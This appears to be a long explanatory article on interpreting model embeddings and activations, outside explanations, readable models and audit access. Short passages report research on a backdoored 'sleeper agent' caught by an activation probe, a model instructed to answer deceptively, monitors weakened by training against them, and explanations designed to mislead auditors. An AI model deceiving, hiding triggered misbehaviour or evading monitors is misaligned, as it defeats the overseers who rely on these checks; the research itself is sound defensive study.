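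The best reply is that nobody inserts such a matrix into a model in use. A trained model has one actual set of embeddings, and which of them are neighbours under a stated measure is a fact about that model. Bouhsine (2026), responding directly to Steck and colleagues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, adds that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every embedding at length one, as it does for CLIP. Scaling the embeddings afterwards doesn't help, because training has already introduced an arbitrary stretch. Bouhsine concedes that ordinary deep networks, without this constraint, can have the problem.

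An analyst can also repeat the search under several measures. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 measures on 19 text-embedding models, checking how well each measure matched known similarities between sentences. For the ten models whose embeddings spread evenly across directions, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation. For the nine whose embeddings varied mostly along a few directions, it improved on cosine by 0.055. The share of total variance in the most variable dimension predicted the size of the gain well. When that share was below 1%, the choice between cosine and the alternatives hardly mattered. The study covers text and agreement with known similarities, so whether the same threshold works for detecting errors in images is an open question.

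Whitening is a more principled check. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, using D = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. The distances after whitening are the same whatever invertible stretch the embeddings had before. But a direction with almost no variation, which may be mostly noise, then counts as much as any other. If a photograph's label doesn't match its neighbours both under cosine distance and after whitening, the choice of measure probably isn't the cause.

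### Two models can share an embedding and use it differently

Even a perfect measure of distance would describe only g, the part of the model that produces the embedding. The network underneath the baseball classifier could also feed a second forest that separates day games from night games. Every photograph would have the same neighbours in both systems, but the systems would make different mistakes.

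The same can happen when two readouts do the same job. Suppose two forests use the same embeddings, with one relying on numbers that respond to mown grass and the other on numbers that respond to players' clothing. Both label ordinary photographs correctly, but only the first fails on a game played on snow. The neighbours are the same for both, so a reviewer who sees only the neighbours can't tell which forest to distrust.

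In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) solved two-layer linear networks exactly and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute similar functions with different representations. Making a network robust to noise in its weights forced its representations to fit the task, but making it accurate on new data or robust to noise in its inputs did not. An embedding is therefore a better guide to function in a network that is robust to weight noise, but an observer with grey-box access cannot test for this robustness, because the test requires disturbing the weights.

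Such an observer can study the readout from outside. If the readout is linear and the provider returns exact scores along with the embeddings, the observer can work out all 4,096 weights and the constant for one class from 4,097 suitably varied examples. The observer could then see which directions in the embedding affect the label, and measure distance in those alone. For a more complicated readout, the observer can only fit an approximation, which can be trusted only on the kinds of input where someone has checked it. If the provider exposes an early layer, the readout h contains most of the model, so fitting it amounts to building a substitute for the model.

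### A probe can read information that the model never uses

A probe may be able to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true even if the model doesn't use this information when it answers. The activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, or the probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with truth.

Testing for use requires a change to the activations. In *activation patching*, researchers transplant an activation from one run of the model into another:

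1. Run the model on one input, such as an image with two objects, and store its activations.
2. Run it on a second input, such as the same image with one object removed.
3. Repeat the second run, but at a chosen layer and position put in the stored activation from the first.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the answer moves from "one" towards "two".

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a probe could read from a network's activations with what happened when those activations were replaced. The network counts squares and rectangles. It divides an image into patches and computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, for each patch and for a summary token that it uses to predict the count. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation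 left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly from an object's patch, yet replacing the activation could change the prediction. A probe could also read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, long before changing that token had any effect on the prediction.

A plausible explanation, which Huang and Chang call preliminary, is that the network moves the count from the patches to the summary token as it processes the image. The count left in the patches at the end is accurate but no longer affects the output. The result comes from a single network and artificial images, although the pattern held across 20 image pairs.

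In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and studied a probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 components, or features. They ranked these features once by how closely they lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

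Next, the team removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

Some of this difference follows from the design, since the team chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% compared with 8.5%, when the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The experiment still shows that the features a probe weights most heavily can be a poor guide to what changes the model's output. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, regardless of which answer was correct.

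Removal tests have their own blind spot. The simplest version deletes the part of an activation h that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), deleting the part of h along w leaves (0, 4). If the model's answers then change, the deleted part probably mattered. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may have used the information even if its answers stay the same, because it can hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route. The deletion can also leave traces of the information behind or damage unrelated information.

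Read-only access doesn't permit any of these tests, because the analyst has to write new values into the model partway through a run. The ranking by influence also needs gradients. An observer who can only read activations can edit the input and see what changes, but removing an object from an image alters thousands of activations at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. A provider willing to build such a service could run the transplant itself and return the result.

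A signal in the activations may still work as an alarm, however, even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a language model that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single direction in the activations separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the examples used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. This didn't require showing that the model used the direction, just as a smoke detector works even though smoke doesn't cause the fire. But the alarm is useful only while the signal accompanies the behaviour, and new kinds of input can break that link. Training a model against a monitor of its activations can also make the monitor less reliable.

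### Neighbours can agree because of a shared false cue

The invented cricket match raised no alarm because the classifier placed it among baseball photographs. A documented counterpart comes from pathology. Laboratories slice and stain tissue before anyone examines it under a microscope, and their methods differ. For *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, several British hospital trusts stained slices of the same tumour by their usual methods. The same scanner photographed all the slices, but the images differed considerably in hue, contrast and saturation.

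Models can pick up these differences. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models that turn tissue images into embeddings. They took 2,000 image patches from five medical centres and five cancer types, and found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours. For nine of the ten models, more of these neighbours shared the patch's medical centre than its cancer type.

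The team then classified patches by the labels of their neighbours and examined the mistakes. They used only two cancer types, each with patches from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, a neighbour with the wrong diagnosis would come from the patch's own centre one time in five. For a model called Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours with the wrong diagnosis came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

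Someone reviewing one of these mistakes could see close neighbours that all have the wrong diagnosis, and neither their distance nor their agreement would look suspicious.

The problem persists in newer models. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 of them on 20,400 small images of tumour and normal tissue. For each image, they compared two average distances:

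- to the five nearest images of the same kind of tissue from a different centre;
- to the five nearest images of the other kind of tissue from the same centre.

If the second distance is smaller, the medical centre outweighs the biology for that image. The share of such images ranged across models from 9% to 99%, and was highest in Hibou-L.

Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed this. Classifying each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in Hibou-L's embedding still separated tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy, because the very nearest neighbours usually matched the image in both tissue and centre. But if one hospital supplies mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue, a model trained on these embeddings can learn to recognise the hospital, and will then fail on images from elsewhere. Grisi and colleagues found that models with better margins on their measure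 lost less accuracy in tests of this kind.

Their measure requires the correct diagnosis for each image, so it can help a hospital choose a model but can't be used to check a case that has not been diagnosed. For a new case, a display could show which centre each neighbour came from, and a reviewer could repeat the search using only examples from other centres. If the neighbours' diagnosis changes, the original agreement may have come from the staining.

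That check works only for cues that somebody thought to record. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* describes a finding by DeGrave and colleagues that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could rely on text markers and on artefacts at the edges of the image. Neither a database of diagnoses and hospital names nor a distance or agreement score could reveal such cues, but someone looking at the neighbours themselves might notice the same marker in the corner of every one.

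### Flat maps distort distances

Analysts often view thousands of embeddings at once by drawing a two-dimensional map, most commonly with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods have to distort distances, because fewer points can be equally far apart on a flat page than in the space the embeddings come from. Only three points can all lie exactly 1 apart on a page, compared with four in three dimensions (the corners of a regular triangular pyramid) and 4,097 in the space of an embedding with 4,096 numbers. If the pyramid's four corners are drawn as a square with sides of 1, the diagonals are 1.41, so two pairs look further apart than the rest. If one corner is drawn in the middle of a triangle formed by the other three, it lies only 0.58 from each of them and looks like the centre of a group that doesn't exist.

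t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, and adjusts the scale to how crowded the area around each point is. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look the same size on the map. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the network. With either method, the gap between two clusters on the map doesn't reliably reflect their real distance, and changing the settings or the random starting point can change the map.

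These distortions matter for the evidence on whether neighbours help people, because the participants in Glasgow and colleagues' experiment saw neighbours from a t-SNE map. The nearest neighbours in the full embedding might have helped them either more or less.

de Jong and colleagues used maps more safely. They coloured the same t-SNE map first by cancer type and then by medical centre, and for Phikon-v2 the clusters matched the centres almost perfectly. This makes the problem visible at a glance, but the finding doesn't depend on the picture, because the team had already counted neighbours in the full embeddings.

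An analyst can avoid this problem by using the map to decide where to look and retrieving the neighbours from the full embedding. To measure how far to trust the map, the analyst can find each point's ten nearest neighbours on the map and in the full embedding, then compare the two lists. If on average only four of the ten match, closeness on the map is an unreliable sign that any two particular cases are close in the embedding.

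### A readable account can pass for a complete one

Sentences about a model's activations are easier to follow than distances or maps. Tong and Yu warn that such sentences can create a "white-box illusion", in which an auditor mistakes fluent descriptions for an understanding of how the model works. They point out that an explanation's readability is independent of its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. A fluent misinterpretation doesn't put the reader on guard the way a noisy account does. The description that named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned is an example.

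An account can also be accurate and still omit what matters. A readout that lists the most likely tokens, for example, can miss anything in the activation that doesn't correspond closely to a word. Natural Language Autoencoders measure how much of an activation's variation a description recovers, but a description that recovers 70% could easily miss whatever decided the output. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the shared features made up only 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and removing them was enough to change answers.

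Barez and colleagues describe the same problem for a safety team that inspects the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing harmful and declares a model safer. A feature with a harmless-sounding description could still contribute to deception, and so could anything outside the 1,000.

Access to the weights doesn't remove the illusion. Barez and colleagues describe studies of networks trained on group operations, a form of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. If researchers can take three attempts to explain networks trained on a single mathematical task, a short description of one activation in a large language model deserves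 considerable caution.

The most practical safeguard is to report exactly what an analysis covered. For example, others can check and extend the claim "We found no sign of deception in layer 20 on these 500 prompts", but this finding falls far short of showing that the model is not deceptive. Auditors can also try a readout on models with deliberately planted flaws to learn how often it misses them, and compare its descriptions with the model's behavior in tests.

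### Which questions about an error can representations answer?

The table applies to a reviewer who can read a model's representations and outputs and has labelled examples, but can't change anything inside the model.

| Question about an error | Can representations answer it? | Reason, or what else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which known examples lie closest to this input? | Yes | The reviewer must state the layer and the measure of distance |
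| Is the input unusually far from every stored example? | Yes | The reviewer needs ordinary inputs for comparison |
| Can a probe read a given property at this layer? | Yes, if the probe succeeds | A failed probe doesn't show that the property is absent |
| Is this prediction likely to be wrong? | Partly | Familiar-looking errors raise no alarm |
| Did a false cue bring these neighbours together? | Partly | Someone must have recorded the cue, or be able to see it in the examples |
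| What was the model representing when it went wrong? | Partly | Readouts can omit or invent details |
| Did a particular piece of information cause the answer? | No | Someone must change the activations and watch the output |
| Which weights produced the error, and how can a developer repair them? | No | The developer needs the weights |
| What is the correct answer? | No | The reviewer needs evidence from outside the model |
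| Is the model free of other faults? | No | No finite set of checks can establish this |

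## How does it compare with explaining a model from outside, or building a readable one?

A reviewer who sees that the invented cricket match lies among baseball photographs still doesn't know which features of the picture led to the label. People who want reasons usually take one of two other approaches. They query a finished model and fit a simple description to its outputs, or they build a model that is readable from the start. Intermediate designs keep an opaque network for the early steps and make only the last step readable.

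### LIME: a simple model around one input

LIME, the method behind the highlighted stretches in the heartbeat study, needs only black-box access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply near one particular input. For a photograph x, the method has five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
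2. Make thousands of copies that hide random patches behind grey, and record the model's output f(z) for each copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
4. Choose a small number of patches, and fit a linear model g to the outputs by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².
5. Read off the coefficients of g. A large positive coefficient means that showing the patch raises the output.

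For text, the method removes words instead of hiding patches.

As an invented example, suppose a photograph has only two patches, the grass and the players' clothing. A classifier gives "baseball" a score of 0.90 when both are visible, 0.70 for the grass alone, 0.30 for the clothing alone and 0.10 for neither. The linear model

g = 0.10 + 0.60 (grass) + 0.20 (clothing)

matches all four scores, so it is fair to say that the grass matters three times as much as the clothing. Now suppose another classifier scores 0.90 when both patches are visible and 0.10 otherwise. With equal weights, the best linear fit is

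g = −0.10 + 0.40 (grass) + 0.40 (clothing),

which is wrong by 0.20 in every case. It suggests that each patch counts by itself, when in fact the classifier responds only to the two together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may be unable to describe a model faithfully even near one input, and suggest showing users how well the fit worked. The choice of patches also limits what LIME can find. If a classifier calls every sepia photograph "retro", hiding parts of the picture won't reveal the reason.

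LIME can expose a false cue directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Someone who looked at a message's neighbours would have had to read whole messages and notice the shared header, whereas LIME put the suspicious words in a short list.

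### An explanation can agree with a model and still mislead

Analysts often judge an outside explanation by how frequently its answers match the model's. This is a poor test of faithfulness when features are correlated. If two features always rise and fall together, a rule based on one can match every answer of a model that uses only the other.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether this could lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each. First they asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

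The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. Its predictions were correct for 83% of the defendants in the test data. They wrote the model as a set of if-then rules so that some students could read it directly, and wrote three other sets of rules as explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw one of the four sets and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

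| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and both wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with both wanted features, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations agreed with the model almost equally often, so agreement can't account for the difference in trust. In their written reasons, the students also mainly cited whether race and gender appeared. The instructions had included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently did not help much.

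Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be explained by the small sample. Because Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the rules to mislead, the experiment shows what a dishonest or careless provider could do, not how often ordinary explanations mislead. In a small follow-up, six other students could request different explanations, including ones organised by race and gender, and only one trusted the model.

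An explanation can also suggest that a model uses race when it doesn't. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. The journalists' model couldn't settle whether COMPAS depends on race, because it described the scores, not how COMPAS calculated them.

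### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She reasons that an explanation reproducing the model's calculation exactly would make the original model unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and users can't tell which.

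Rudin's main example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

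(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, for example, the algorithm would add a rule only if doing so reduced the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

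The rule list also uses sex, which the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study thought a bail model should leave out. Because the list is readable, everyone can see this and argue about it, which is the advantage Rudin has in mind. But a readable rule can still be unfair. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) describe a benefits rule that rejects anyone unemployed for more than six months. The rule is clear, but it may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave, and only data on its effects would show whether it does. They also point out that thousands of simple rules can together be too much for anyone to follow.

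### Is the loss of accuracy a myth?

Many developers accept opaque models because they expect readable ones to make more mistakes. Rudin calls it a "myth" that this trade-off always exists. The claim mainly concerns tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results mattered more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data. The team's most accurate models were simple ones.

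Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models can do well. If outcomes are partly random, as with arrests or electrical faults, a very flexible model fits the noise and does worse on new cases. Developers therefore have to use less complex models, and many quite different ones are then about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. Among so many good models, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, add that developers can also choose among these models for other properties, such as fairness, without losing performance.

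Evidence from tabular data supports a weaker claim, that the loss is often small. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On five of them, either logistic regression or a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best opaque model. On the other two, the better of these readable models fell short by 0.10 and 0.19. XNNTab, a neural network designed to have readable features, reduced those gaps to about 0.06 and less than 0.01. Rudin objects to comparisons that use old tree-building methods, which choose one split at a time and can miss a better tree that modern algorithms would find. That may explain part of the gaps, but a developer can't assume it explains all of them.

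Finding a good readable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For classification, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would perform best on it. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. The study didn't include opaque models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one.

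### Why images and language are harder

A rule list works when its terms already mean something, as in "more than three prior offences". But a reader learns nothing about baseball from a rule about the brightness of one pixel in an image. Something has to turn the pixels into useful features first, and large neural networks do this most accurately.

In 2018 Rudin argued that even in computer vision, developers could build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, cites neural networks that use case-based reasoning and are as accurate as unconstrained ones. But a person can't work through these networks' calculations as they could with a rule list. By 2025 Rudin accepted that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks. They do so because these tasks have little noise. A photograph of a chair always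 shows a chair, so added complexity can keep improving a model's accuracy, which it can't do when the task is predicting future arrests.

Some defenders of opaque models add that people can't explain their own perception either. *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, Jessica's post on a statistics blog, discusses Geoffrey Hinton's observation that people can't say exactly how they recognise a handwritten 2. It quotes a colleague's reply that a model is an abstraction people have made, and we can ask to understand it even if we can't understand ourselves. The colleague also concedes that simple models still lag behind in some areas. The reply is a good reason to want readable models, but it doesn't make them accurate on images. For images, it is more realistic to keep the opaque network for the early steps and make the later ones readable.

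### Wrapper boxes: let the neighbours decide

Neighbours displayed next to a network's answer play no part in producing it. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) change this by replacing the network's readout with a classic model that decides by reference to training examples. They train the network as usual, then give the classic model the embeddings from the layer before the output. In one version, the k nearest neighbours vote on the label. In another, a decision tree sends the input to a group of training examples, which vote. The third version groups the training examples into a few clusters and gives the input the label of the nearest cluster.

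If five neighbours voted, the baseball classifier would correctly reject the invented football crowd, because only two of the five are labelled "baseball". It would still accept the cricket match, because the wrapper doesn't correct the embedding.

Su and colleagues tested three language models on recognising toxic statements and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after a wrapper replaced the readout. The original models scored about 81% to 83% on the first task and 90% to 92% on the second.

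| Wrapper | Toxic statements | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0 to +1.0 | −0.8 to +0.1 |
| Decision tree | −0.2 to +0.3 | −0.9 to +0.2 |
| Clusters | −1.0 to −0.2 | −2.8 to −0.1 |

These losses are small, but overall accuracy can hide a change in the kinds of error. For one model, the decision tree caught about 12 percentage points fewer of the toxic statements, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points because the tree also wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. A moderator who cares mainly about missed abuse would not consider this version equivalent to the original.

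Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, apply a similar idea to large pretrained models for tables. Their final layer computes a weighted average of the training labels,

ŷ = Σ w_i y_i,

where w_i is the weight of training example i. On 55 datasets, this performed about as well as existing models of the same kind. They measure how easy a prediction is to inspect by the perplexity of the weights, exp(−Σ w_i ln w_i), which is roughly the number of examples that matter. If five examples share the weight equally, it is 5, and a person can look at all of them. If a thousand do, the average is still exact but nobody will check it.

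Wrapper boxes have the same trade-off. An explanation is complete only if the user sees every example used to make the prediction. Showing only some of them makes the explanation simpler but less faithful, and using fewer examples to make the prediction may reduce accuracy.

A wrapper's explanation applies only to the wrapper. Su and colleagues' wrapper isn't meant to imitate the original network and can give different answers from it. An outsider with embeddings and labelled examples can build a wrapper without any weights, but its neighbours explain the outsider's classifier, not the provider's decision. The neighbours' vote also doesn't explain why the network placed those examples close together.

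Because the examples determine the answer, a person can contest the answer by contesting the examples. For each prediction, Su and colleagues looked for a set of training examples whose removal would change it. With nearest neighbours, they always found such a set, but its median size was 211 examples for toxic statements and about 78 for sentence pairs. Few people could show that so many examples were wrong. The test also left the embeddings unchanged, although the network had learned them partly from the removed examples. They have not yet tested whether wrapper boxes help users.

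### Concept bottlenecks: correct a step in the middle

A *concept bottleneck* makes the intermediate representation itself readable. One part of the model predicts named concepts from the input, and the other predicts the label from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = h(ĉ)

Suppose a bottleneck version of the baseball classifier predicts three concepts for the cricket match: a bat (0.9), grass (1.0) and a wicket (0.1). Its readout computes

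s = 2 (bat) + (grass) − 4 (wicket) − 1,

and turns s into a probability with the same formula as a probe. Here s is 1.4, so the probability of "baseball" is 80%. A reviewer who can see the wicket changes its value from 0.1 to 1. The score falls to −2.2 and the probability to 10%. The reviewer has corrected the model's mistake without needing to know how it weighs the concepts, which matters more in medicine, where the link between findings and a diagnosis can be complicated.

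Developers using this design need concept labels for the training data, and the model's final label can depend only on what the concepts capture. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that ordinary networks did better than concept bottleneck models on artificial data when the concepts left out relevant information. The explanation also isn't guaranteed to be faithful, because a predicted value such as 0.13 for "wicket" may carry extra information that the readout has learned to use, a problem researchers call leakage.

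*CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP to avoid labelling each image. An expert writes a list of concepts, such as "pointy-eared", and CLIP scores how well each one matches the image. A simple statistical classifier then chooses the label from the scores. But the user has to trust another opaque model to recognise the concepts, and CLIP's scores are hard to interpret.

Laguna and colleagues developed a way to correct concepts in an ordinary network that has already been trained:

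1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z, using a small set of labelled examples.
2. Let the user enter the right concept values c′. Then search for new activations z′ that stay close to z but make the probe predict c′, by minimising λ L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). L measures the error in the concepts, d is the distance between the activations, and λ sets the balance.
3. Put z′ into the rest of the network and read the new output.

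The method works only if the network uses the information the probe reads. Entering the correct concepts improved predictions on animal photographs but hardly affected the original networks' predictions on chest X-rays. Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the readout so that correcting concepts would improve its predictions. Afterwards, corrections also helped on the X-rays, and by more than they did in a concept bottleneck. On artificial data, fine-tuning worked with as few as 50 labelled examples.

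Before any corrections, the fine-tuned X-ray network was slightly better than the original at recognising which images contained a finding, with an AUROC of 0.808 compared with 0.789. The concept bottleneck scored 0.765. So, at least on this task, it is possible to make a network correctable without losing accuracy. But the task makes corrections look especially useful, because the network had to detect whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts included individual findings such as a fracture. Entering those correctly almost answers the question. The corrections also came from the dataset's labels, whereas doctors would sometimes make mistakes.

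Like activation patching, this method needs more than read-only access, and fine-tuning also requires the ability to change the readout.

### Predicting visible parts first

*Greybox XAI* uses parts of an object as its concepts, so a user can check them against the image. A neural network marks the regions where it detects each part. The system reduces these regions to a list of ones and zeros showing which parts are present, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the list. For a photograph of a building, the explanation might be that the style is Gothic because the image contains a pointed arch and a trefoil arch.

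On about 1,500 photographs of buildings in four styles, the system was right 94.0% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the best opaque model. On a collection of everyday objects, the figures were 88.3% and 90.9%. Most of the loss on buildings seems to come from errors in detecting the parts. When the logistic regression received the correct list of parts, it reached 97.7%, higher than the best opaque model. A user who could correct the list might therefore recover the lost accuracy, though the paper reports no test of this with people.

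Some errors come from the list of parts itself, which doesn't record their number, size or position. Art historians associate rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes with both Baroque and Renaissance buildings. The regression gives these parts weights of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.10 towards Baroque, but only 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04 towards Renaissance. When the system has only these parts to judge by, it favours Baroque by 0.30 to 0.06. Developers can find this problem by reading the weights, which they couldn't do with an ordinary network.

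The part detector remains opaque. In one failure, it marked parts that weren't in the photograph, and the regression used them to reach the wrong style. The explanation correctly described how the system chose the label, even though the building didn't have those parts. A user could notice the error by comparing the marked regions with the photograph. However, the method requires someone to mark the parts in every training image.

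### Comparing the designs

All of these designs except LIME apply to models that produce a label or a number. Even LIME explains only one score at a time, so none of them fully explains why a language model wrote one paragraph rather than another.

| Design | What the user sees | Is the explanation faithful? | Accuracy lost | Labels needed | Can the user correct an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
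| LIME | The words or patches that matter most | Approximately, and only near one input | None | None | No |
| Readable model | The whole rule or formula | Yes | Often little for tables, but much more for images and text | Outcomes | Yes, by correcting an input or asking the developer to change a rule |
| Neighbours beside the original network | Similar examples | To the embedding, but not to the readout | None | Trusted labels for the stored examples | No |
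| Wrapper box | The examples that voted | For the last step, if the user sees every vote | From a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.0 | Outcomes | Sometimes, by getting many examples removed |
| Concept bottleneck | Named concepts and their values | For the last step, apart from leakage | Depends on whether the concepts are complete | Outcomes and concepts | Yes, by changing a concept |
| Concept editing, as in Laguna and colleagues | Concepts that a probe reads from the network | Only if the network uses what the probe reads | None in the X-ray test | Concepts for a small set of examples | Yes, but sometimes only after fine-tuning |
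| *Greybox XAI* | Detected parts and their weights | For the last step | About 2.5 points | Outcomes and marked parts | In principle, by changing the list of parts |

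## How much more do auditors find when they can see inside?

In tests so far, reading activations has helped auditors less than theory suggests, and well-designed questioning has often done better. Unlike a reviewer, who checks one output at a time, an auditor has to judge a whole model, often without knowing what flaw to look for. For example, a model that gives only praise to one company's employees will look normal to everyone else. In theory, an auditor who can see inside might notice such a flaw without asking exactly the right question.

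### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because queries can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions can be filled in about 1.1 trillion ways, and a million queries would cover fewer than one in a million of them. If a flaw affects one input in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of missing it. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and they can miss failures that depend on an unusual trigger.

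An auditor limited to queries also can't study a system's components separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the language model or from a filter in front of it. An auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model would be safe without the filter.

Audit results also depend on which questions auditors ask. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. And a developer who knows the test can change the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

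Casper and colleagues list the techniques that become possible with each kind of access:

| Access | Techniques it adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets, and searches for inputs that make the system fail |
| Grey-box, with sampling probabilities | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| White-box, or an equivalent service | Searches guided by gradients, changes to activations, mechanistic interpretability, fine-tuning |
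| Outside-the-box | Reviews of the training data, source code and development methods, and better-targeted tests |

Ordinary grey-box access is listed as adding only one technique, mostly because the list leaves out activations. An auditor who also had them could train probes, for instance. But the most powerful techniques on the list need gradients or the ability to change the model, which an auditor who can only read activations doesn't have.

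Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### What an auditor can establish with queries

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. It argues that evidence from queries can be attributed definitively to the system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. For example, a developer's documents may show that the training data did not include race, but the model may still have learned to infer race from postcodes. The auditor has to test the model to find out.

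Cen and Alur also acknowledge that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so an auditor may need documents or grey-box information, such as log-probabilities, as well.

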